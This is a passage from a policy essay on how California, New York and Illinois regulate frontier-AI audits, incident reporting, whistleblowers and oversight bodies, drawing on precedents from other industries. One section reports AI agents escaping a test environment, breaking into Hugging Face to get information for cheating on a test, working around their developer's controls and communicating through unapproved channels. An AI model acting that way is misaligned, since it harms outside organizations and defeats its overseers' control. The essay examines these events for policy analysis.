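Accounting has long had that problem, but supporters didn't mention Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 discredited its auditor, in their statements about the three bills. Bennett's analysis, the fullest official defense of the audit duty, relied on the oil industry's climate research instead. The comparison with accounting was therefore drawn afterwards, although SB 1047's drafters do seem to have had financial law in mind. The bill required the auditor to assess "internal controls", a lead auditor to sign the report, and a senior executive to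 sign a yearly statement of compliance. American law makes similar demands of public companies.

In the 1930s, after the stock market crash of 1929, the United States began requiring publicly traded companies to have outside accountants check their accounts. At a Senate hearing in 1933, an accountant named Arthur Carter said his profession would check the companies' own bookkeepers. Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited him, and Carter answered, "Our conscience." The Securities and Exchange Commission had legal power over company accounts, but for almost seventy years the profession mostly wrote its own auditing standards and reviewed its own work.

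Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had audited Enron since 1985. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing much more than the audit fee if it upset Enron. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's experts on accounting rules, objected to how Enron accounted for some of its deals, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the account. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt within a month. Andersen employees had shredded Enron documents, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

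Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a few weeks after another Andersen client, the phone company WorldCom, revealed a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. Companies still pay for their own audits, but the act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required the partner leading a company's audit to be replaced after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers auditors, writes their standards, inspects their work and can punish them.

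| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53, July 2025 draft | Public companies' accounts since 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer | A committee of independent directors |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The company |
| What the auditor checks | The bill's safety duties | The developer's own framework | The accounts, against accounting standards |
| Who writes rules for auditors | A state agency, with the Board of Frontier Models' approval | No one | The oversight board |
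| Who inspects auditors' work | No one | No one | The oversight board |
| What the public sees | A redacted report | Anonymized summaries | The auditor's opinion |

Enron by itself is a poor argument for requiring audits, because the United States already required them when Enron failed. It is a much better argument for rules about auditors, because Congress responded by keeping the audit requirement and changing who supervised the auditors.

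Nobody knows how many frauds the reforms have prevented. The oversight board found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023, although it deliberately picks audits that are likely to have problems. The reforms were expensive, especially for small companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smaller ones from having to hire an auditor to vouch for their internal controls.

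SB 1047 came closer to the post-Enron system than anything else in the debate. By January 2027 a state agency would have had to issue binding rules to protect the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of AI audits, and those rules could have banned auditors from consulting work. An auditor who lied in a report could have faced a civil penalty. But the audits were due to begin in 2026, so in the first year auditors would have had little guidance beyond what the bill called "best practices for auditors". SB 53's draft was closer to the 1933 system. It called the auditor "independent" without defining the word, and it capped the penalty for a dishonest auditor at $10,000.

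AI auditors would probably find it harder to be independent than accountants do. San Francisco Public Press counted five companies covered by SB 53, and the Institute for Law & AI later counted fewer. Andersen had more than two thousand public companies as clients and still gave way to one of its biggest. A firm that specializes in auditing frontier developers might have three clients, and losing one could put it out of business.

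Accounting does help supporters answer the complaint about missing standards. Accountants had few agreed auditing rules in the early 1930s either. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the assets of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist, including stock supposedly held in warehouses. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, had checked the paperwork without visiting the warehouses, which was normal practice. The next year the profession told auditors to watch companies count their stock.

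So an audit duty can start before good standards exist, and the standards can improve as auditors make mistakes. That is encouraging if society can tolerate the mistakes. But the bills' supporters were worried about harms they thought nobody should learn about by experience, so weak early AI audits could be dangerous if the public took them as proof that a model was safe. Newsom's worry about a "false sense of security" applies better to audits than to the size thresholds he was criticizing.

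### A dam and a boiler

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Brazilian rules required the mine's owner, Vale, to have engineers declare the dam stable. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD had done so months earlier, although it had calculated a safety margin well below what specialists advising Vale recommended. In emails that Brazilian investigators later obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer predicted in 2018 that Vale would press his team to sign even if the dam failed the calculation. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

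The Brumadinho dam is a closer parallel to the AI bills than Enron in one way, because a private company was certifying safety for a client that could take its business elsewhere. TÜV SÜD could also use established engineering methods for calculating whether a dam will hold, and AI auditors would have no equivalent. The inspectors apparently had enough information to be worried, so better science alone would not have solved the problem. Someone other than Vale needed to choose the inspectors, or at least check their work.

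Inspections by a third party worked better for steam boilers. In 1866, a year after a boiler explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,100 people, a group of businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It inspected the boilers it insured and had to pay if one exploded, so it had good reason to want strict inspections. Hartford developed its own specifications for safe boilers decades before the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. Many American states still accept inspections by insurers' employees who hold an official qualification.

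Boiler explosions became much rarer during the twentieth century, partly because of inspections and partly because manufacturers had better steel and designs. The boiler case shows that private inspectors can do good work before a government has written detailed standards, at least when mistakes cost them money. That condition is hard to reproduce for AI. Hartford could base its prices on frequent explosions, but an insurer has no record of AI catastrophes to work from, and a disaster on the scale the bills described could bankrupt it. None of the three bills, in the versions the legislatures passed, required developers to carry insurance. A government could still reproduce part of the financial incentive by making auditors liable for careless work, so that they would risk more than losing the client.

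These cases give qualified support to mandatory audits. Outsiders can find problems in technical industries, and they often don't need perfect standards to begin. But auditors who depended on the companies they audited failed to prevent some very large disasters. The audit clauses in the California bills did little to prevent such dependence, apart from the rules that SB 1047 left to be written later.

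### The audits that came afterwards

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped from SB 53. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply. Auditors under SB 53 would have had much the same job, starting two years later.

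Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. That is an improvement on SB 53, although a process can work as intended and still be inadequate. The law firm compares the requirement with audits of the largest online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act and with a South Carolina law on the design of services for children.

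The EU's Digital Services Act shows how a legislature can protect auditors' independence in a few lines. Platforms still choose and pay their auditors, but a firm can't take the job if it sold the platform related services in the previous year, can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and can't charge a fee that depends on the result. These rules resemble the ones Congress wrote after Enron. California's legislators could have put similar rules into SB 1047 without waiting for a state agency.

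California has addressed auditors in a separate bill, AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee when it added the audit to SB 53. The bill reached its final form in September 2026. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in 2025 required AI auditors to enroll with the state, pay a fee and describe their methods before doing any audit required by state law. The public could report auditor misconduct, and the state would keep those reports while the auditor was enrolled and for ten years afterward. According to the Legislature's analysis, auditing firms also could not punish employees who reported violations, which would have protected someone in the position of Andersen's Carl Bass if his firm had broken the rules.

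Enrollment is a much weaker check than inspection, since the state would know who the auditors were without looking at their work. Even so, the Government Operations Agency expected enrollment to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* shows that the bill covered only audits that a state statute requires, and SB 53 doesn't require any. As written in 2025, the bill would have regulated auditors for frontier developers only after California restored the audit requirement it had just removed.

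SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, makes audits voluntary. A July analysis by the California State Assembly, apparently of this bill, describes an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems that go well beyond the legal minimum and achieve "demonstrable outcomes". The bill it analyzed also allowed universities and nonprofits to act as auditors, and some of them would depend less on developers' fees than a commercial firm would. An audit against an outside standard can be a better test than the Illinois audit, because the developer hasn't written the standard. But the companies that volunteer are probably the ones that least need checking.

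On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Those are three of the main elements of Sarbanes-Oxley, but the accord lacks that law's legal force. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings can replace the auditor or leave the accord without breaking any law. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but that person will have no statute to enforce.

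## Do the precedents support incident reporting and whistleblower protection?

Incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal a failure within days, whereas an annual audit may not find it until months later. All three bills included incident reporting and whistleblower protections at some stage. The California Report makes the fullest case for these provisions based on other industries, citing aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity.

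### What a developer has to report

SB 1047 as vetoed and the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 would both have required developers to report certain events even if nobody was harmed. These were a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, a theft or leak of its weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and certain unauthorized uses. SB 1047 counted such an event only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, while New York's bill required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk. A failed control often reveals an existing danger without increasing it, and New York's wording covers that case more clearly.

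SB 53 was closer to those two bills at first than in its final form. Bennett described the July 2025 draft, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the final law. DWT explains that New York copied the final definition in 2026.

| Event | SB 1047 as vetoed, RAISE as passed | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as signed, RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | If tied to a higher risk of critical harm | Always | Only if it leads to death or injury |
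| Loss of control of a model | If tied to a higher risk of critical harm | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | Only if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer | If it acts on its own or defeats a control, with the same link to risk | Outside a test designed to provoke this | Outside such a test, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The California State Assembly's analysts listed the narrower definition among the changes lawmakers had made "to address opposition concerns". They also wrote in that document that the reporting system aims to catch potential harms before they become catastrophes. A reporting duty that mostly begins after a death or an injury is poorly suited to that aim.

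Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because loose criteria in other fields had sometimes buried important reports among minor ones. They also recommended reviewing the list often and considering whether to let the agency widen it. California followed only the first recommendation, since SB 53's yearly review of definitions does not cover "critical safety incident". In New York, the office that receives the reports must at least recommend changes to the law each year.

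SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while the 72 hours in SB 1047 and both versions of the RAISE Act could start as soon as the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. A company that is slow to reach a conclusion therefore gains time under SB 53 but not under the RAISE Act. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority of imminent danger within 24 hours. The analysts gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped someone make a biological weapon. The developer would call law enforcement at once and still have 15 days to file with the Office of Emergency Services.

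The public will see very little of these filings. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain them through a records request, and that even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary that names no company, and New York's first summary is due in 2028. The vetoed version of SB 1047 did not require one.

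### How aviation learned to report near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly after the controller cleared their approach. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots through an internal reporting program, but it had no established channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

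The Federal Aviation Administration started a national reporting program in 1975 and promised not to punish most pilots who admitted their mistakes. Many pilots were still wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the program as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of what went wrong. Experienced aviation staff read each report, sometimes phone for details, and then remove the name. They return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, as proof of filing. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their license, provided that they reported within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent and they have had no violation in the past five years. Crimes and accidents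 aren't protected. NASA alerts the FAA and others in the industry to hazards they can fix, and it publishes the lessons.

The system has collected about two million reports. It depends on a receiver who cannot punish the sender, on staff who understand what they are reading, and on people who can act on the warnings. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

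The California working group also cited the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, but mistakenly credited it with the NASA program's offer of limited immunity. An aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. The board's investigators examine the wreckage, read the flight recorders and publish what they find. The board can't fine anyone, and people suing for damages can't use its conclusions about an accident as evidence.

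SB 53 is closer to the NTSB's rules than to NASA's program, since it requires companies to report. But it lacks most of the list of serious incidents in which nobody dies, while SB 1047 had such a list.

### Reports that never arrive

Vaccine reporting has helped catch a serious danger, but it also misses many reactions. Since 1990 anyone in the United States has been able to report a suspected reaction to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, and health workers must report certain kinds. In 1999, after the system received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies given a new rotavirus vaccine, officials suspended use of the vaccine within a year of its approval, and the manufacturer withdrew it. But doctors reported a much larger share of severe reactions than of mild ones. A 1995 study by Steven Rosenthal and Robert Chen estimated that the system captured 72 percent of polio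 cases caused by the oral polio vaccine and less than 1 percent of rashes after the measles vaccine.

This is somewhat reassuring about SB 53, because its definition covers mainly the shocking cases. Under a broader law, a developer's staff might report an agent that broke into another company but overlook ten small escapes that led up to it.

Cybersecurity gives a better idea of how companies behave, since a business that reports a break-in may lose customers. In 2022 and 2023 the FBI spent months inside the network of Hive, a criminal group that locked victims' files and demanded payment. The bureau could see whom Hive had attacked, and its director said only about 20 percent of the victims had gone to law enforcement. Companies don't always report even when the law requires it. Hackers took the data of 57 million Uber users in 2016, more than a decade after California began requiring companies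 to tell people about such breaches. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret for a year. A jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

A 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047. To encourage honest reporting, Congress barred regulators from basing an enforcement action on a report alone. The working group noted an estimate that handling the reports would cost billions of dollars over ten years, and the agency still had not finished writing the rules by the end of 2025.

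Bommasani and colleagues concluded that reporting works best when the reporter also wants the problem fixed or when the law rewards reporting. None of the three AI bills offered companies leniency for reporting. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have both received the reports and brought the lawsuits. The FAA abandoned that arrangement after a year. The California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis shows that SB 53 also originally sent reports to the attorney general. The final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office can pass them to state agencies, and the law does not stop the attorney general from using them against the company that filed them.

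Full immunity would go too far, because it could have protected OpenAI from the state's lawsuit over the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. NASA's limits suggest a compromise that would waive the penalty for an unintended near miss if the company reports it promptly, but would offer no protection if someone else is harmed.

### Pilots and AI companies

NASA can keep a pilot who reports a mistake anonymous by removing the pilot's name and a few details, because the pilot is one of many thousands. SB 53 covers only a handful of developers. If California's first summary describes an unreleased model that escaped from a test, most informed readers will guess whose it was. The state can prevent this by making the summary vague, but then other companies will learn little from it.

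A pilot also has different motives from a developer, because he is on the plane and has a strong personal reason to want the hazard removed. A developer that reports a failure risks lawsuits and criticism from its rivals. Developers do share an interest in preventing accidents, since, as supporters of the bills argued, an accident at one company could turn the public against all of them. American airlines compete with one another too, and they have pooled flight data since 2007 after removing details that identify the carrier. That program works partly because there are dozens of airlines, which makes it hard to tell which one a report came from.

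Perhaps the engineer is the right counterpart to the pilot. The big AI companies employ thousands of people, and a neutral office could take their reports, remove the names of the person and the company, and warn every developer about the hazard. SB 53 lets members of the public, presumably including employees, report incidents, but it doesn't require the state to review their reports.

The law is weakest on warning other companies. The state can forward an incident report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but other developers aren't on that list. United's near miss shows the danger of not passing on a warning. The working group had suggested that agencies share anonymized findings with the rest of the industry.

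### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models, with their safeguards relaxed, in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. The models included GPT-5.6 and what OpenAI called an "even more capable pre-release model", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The AI agents running on these models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI said the agents were after secret information that would help them cheat on the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

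Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 puts the company's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July. Counting from that date, the four versions of the law give these results:

| Law | Did OpenAI have to report it? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, if Newsom had signed it | Probably | The attorney general | 23 July |
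| RAISE as passed in June 2025, if it had been in force | Very probably | The attorney general and the state's emergency services division | 23 July |
| SB 53 | No, according to the state | The Office of Emergency Services, if it had qualified | 4 August, if it had qualified |
| RAISE as amended | No, since it takes effect in 2027 and uses California's definition | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, if it had applied | 23 July, if it had applied |

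SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in on two grounds, because the models did something no user had requested and OpenAI's controls failed. OpenAI could still have argued that one attack on a software company did not increase the risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. That argument would have been harder to make in New York, where evidence of a higher risk was enough. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

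Under SB 53 the loss of control wasn't reportable because it killed or injured nobody, and no one has suggested that the damage approached $1 billion. The clause on deception might have applied, since the agents worked around OpenAI's controls and communicated through channels it had not approved, but that isn't clearly the same as deceiving OpenAI. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the incident fell short of the reporting threshold. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

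The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have covered the break-in, because it counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and Hugging Face must have spent money on its response. The break-in probably falls outside the final law because lawmakers narrowed the bill in its last weeks.

The effect of a report is harder to judge. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents, and a confidential filing would not have informed the public. The case for a reporting duty is stronger for incidents that nobody outside the company noticed. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. His office said it still didn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed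 questions.

The state took months to get that far. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. OpenAI volunteered some information. It told CBS News, as reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, that it had notified the affected organizations and published its findings, and it disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with the websites of two federal agencies. After the lawsuit, OpenAI said the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company had found.

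According to reporters, Bonta's claims rest on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law rather than on SB 53. He is seeking $2,500 for each violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping before the attack. If that is true, a short reporting deadline alone would not have helped, because every version of the reporting duty depends on what the developer has noticed. The working group had warned that companies can report only what they are equipped to detect.

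OpenAI has since asked California to address part of this by amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for behavior that could breach another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would fix the detection problem but not the reporting problem, since a company could still withhold what it found from the state. On 18 November, California published its own recommendations for new legislation, which include ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

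As of early December 2026, no incident report filed under SB 53 was publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the law keeps the reports confidential and the first summary isn't due until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concluded that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

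The incidents also bear some resemblance to the two flights in 1974. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests going back to April. If Anthropic knew about the first break-in in the spring and had had a way to warn its rivals, OpenAI might have checked its own test environment before July, but it isn't clear that Anthropic knew. Even if it had reported that break-in to California the same day, SB 53 would not have given the state an explicit way to warn OpenAI.

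### Employees who speak up

In June 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them involved none. A few weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that OpenAI pressed departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The signers asked AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

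SB 1047 would have largely met these requests. An employee could have told the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if the company had broken no law. The bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. The July draft of SB 53 protected every employee of a large developer, along with outside firms that helped it assess risk. The final version covers only employees who handle safety risks. It dropped protection for the outside specialists who test a model before its release, even though few other outsiders see the model that early.

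SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the employees it covers. A developer can't use a contract to stop them from going to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and send the complaints to directors every quarter, leaving out any director a complaint accuses. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

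The letter's boldest request was protection for employees who go to journalists, which the section doesn't provide. The section also doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports, among the places where a covered employee can safely report a concern. An engineer who reports a near miss to that office would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

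New York's lawmakers dropped the RAISE Act's whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law makes up for some of the loss. Since 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers more people than SB 53's whistleblower section, and it doesn't require the danger to be catastrophic.

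The working group's precedents for whistleblower protection were mostly other statutes, such as the federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers government employees. These statutes show how to draft protections but not whether they work. Better evidence comes from a study of corporate fraud by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, who examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job.

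The tobacco case, which the working group used to argue for disclosure, also involved a famous whistleblower, Jeffrey Wigand. He had been head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and a confidentiality agreement still bound him after the company fired him in 1993. CBS interviewed him in 1995 but held the interview back because its lawyers feared the company would sue. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand and dropped the case only as part of the industry's settlement talks with the states. SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts addresses that kind of threat, but only for reports to officials or within the company.

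### When a company breaks only its own rules

The working group pointed out that a developer could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Suppose a company's policy promises two weeks of testing whether a new model helps people make dangerous pathogens. A rival is about to launch, so managers release the model after four days of testing. An engineer on the testing team knows this. Nobody has been harmed, and the model may well be safe.

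California's general whistleblower law would have given her little help, because a company's policy is not a law. SB 53 indirectly solves much of the problem by requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework and allowing a fine if it doesn't, so the early release is now illegal. The engineer can report it under the special section, and a colleague in marketing who found out could rely on the general law, but a contractor on the testing team could rely on neither.

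The gap remains for smaller developers, which don't have to write a framework. Large developers may also be able to avoid the rule. They have 30 days to publish a material change to their framework, so managers could shorten the testing period, release the model the next day and explain the change a month later. A framework that promises only "appropriate" testing would be even harder to violate.

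In those cases the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. She can't honestly claim that, because she knows only that the company skipped ten days of tests that might have shown whether the danger exists. SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard would have been easier for her to meet, because skipping a promised test is a reason to call a risk unreasonable even when nobody knows how big it is.

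A legislature could protect anyone who reports that a developer of any size has departed from a published safety commitment, and could require companies to announce changes to their commitments before a release. But some companies would respond by publishing fewer commitments.

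## Does frontier AI need its own public body?

Audits and incident reports need competent officials to handle them. The first draft of SB 1047 gave this work to a Frontier Model Division, which California's lawmakers removed from the bill in August 2024. New York's legislature had not asked for such a body, but the December 2025 deal over the RAISE Act included one.

### How California's regulator shrank

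Wiener first placed the Division in the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have sent it yearly certifications and incident reports. The Division would have published summaries, advised the attorney general about possible violations, issued safety standards and charged developers fees to cover its costs. It would also have hosted confidential meetings where developers could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law. No provision in the later laws does as much to help one company warn another. In 1974, United Airlines had no established way to warn other airlines. The Division could not have blocked a model's release, because the bill left that decision to the developer.

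By July 2024 lawmakers had put a five-member Board of Frontier Models in charge of the Division. Andreessen Horowitz wanted limits on the Division's discretion, and in a July letter Anthropic proposed removing it. Anthropic thought the law should mostly hold companies responsible for disasters caused by their carelessness, and should not tell them in advance which precautions to take. Such a law would not need an agency to write standards.

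That reasoning is sound, but the legislature passed a different kind of law. In August it removed the Division but kept the advance duties, including reasonable care, a safety framework and a yearly audit, so someone still had to work out what those duties meant in practice. Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that Anthropic then told Newsom the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, although the company still worried about overly broad enforcement.

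The Board stayed in the bill and grew to nine members. The governor would have appointed five, subject to the Senate's approval: one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and one expert each in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and critical infrastructure cybersecurity. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed the other two members. The Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's administration, would have written the audit rules and updated the computing threshold, with the Board's approval. The agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, even if training became cheaper.

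The Board would have been a committee that voted on rules. Incident reports would have gone to the attorney general, whose lawyers would have had to find their own technical help.

SB 53 has no Board either. DWT points out that the agency responsible for the law has no broad power to write rules, so California can add detail only by passing another law.

### The office New York added

New York's office came out of bargaining between Hochul and the legislature. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless lawmakers replaced its whole text with California's. The compromise removed the act's strongest duty, the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It also created an office, the kind of body California had given up, to receive the reports that the June version would have sent to the attorney general. Hochul's signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine,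 lists the office among her terms for signing.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, puts the office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office must review every incident report that a developer files and may review reports from the public. Every three months, large developers must also send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential and can cover unreleased models.

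The office can write rules to carry out the act and may consider asking for more information, such as what a company learned after an incident. It has no express power to inspect a developer, test a model or set a minimum safety standard.

A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement mostly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the act does not let the office reject a company because its models are dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

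| | Early SB 1047 | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | New office in DFS |
| Who can add detail to the law | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval | No one, except to recognize federal reporting standards | New office in DFS |
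| Can that body block a release? | No | No | No | No |

Hochul named the new body the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that DIGIT's first full-time employee would be Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Hochul announced his appointment on 21 September, a little over three months before the law takes effect. DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the law, and the state promised more hires in the following weeks and months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

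Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and a team to carry out the act, and that officials had not said how big the office would eventually be. The act does not specify how to divide the costs among developers. If five companies split the $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $2 million.

The registration portal opened in November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says DFS wants each quarterly summary within 30 days of the quarter's end. The first summaries will probably arrive in April, so nobody can yet judge how well the office reads them.

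On 10 November Hochul launched a research center at Binghamton University, where 80 researchers will test whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. The center will also help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* noted that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. It therefore could not have examined the unreleased model that took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

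A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced her own unit to lead enforcement of the act (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). The unit was still looking for lawyers in late November (Legal 500, *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*, 2026).

### Can a state do this job?

Officials who read every developer's reports can learn things that no single company knows. If three companies separately describe agents that escaped a test environment, only someone who sees all three reports can tell that the problem is common.

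Critics doubt that a state can hire good enough people, since AI companies pay far more than governments do. DIGIT's first hire, a compliance lawyer, is well qualified to check whether a company kept its promises, but judging the safety tests themselves takes a different kind of expert. New York hopes to find such experts at Binghamton, and it may succeed, because academics can do this work without leaving their universities.

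Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is some evidence that governments can recruit specialists. It has hired researchers from leading AI companies and tested several companies' models before release. However, it works with the companies' consent and has no power to regulate them, which may be one reason they give it access to their models.

Critics are right that agencies write rules too slowly, but legislatures are usually slower. Under SB 1047, audits would have started a year before the deadline for the rules on how to conduct them, and the federal rules on reporting cyber incidents were still unfinished more than three years after Congress ordered them. Even so, New York's office can ask developers for a new kind of report by issuing a regulation, while California would have to pass a new law.

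Opponents also say that a state regulator duplicates federal work. A White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation. No federal regulator currently does DIGIT's work, and DIGIT, like California's Office of Emergency Services, can accept an equivalent federal reporting standard if one appears.

Duplication among the states is a bigger problem. California, New York and Illinois will each need people who can understand the same report from the same company, and few people can. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would make good use of New York's decision to put the office in DFS. One good team could then read the reports for several states, though sharing them would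 not give the other states reviewers of their own.

### What the steamboat laws teach

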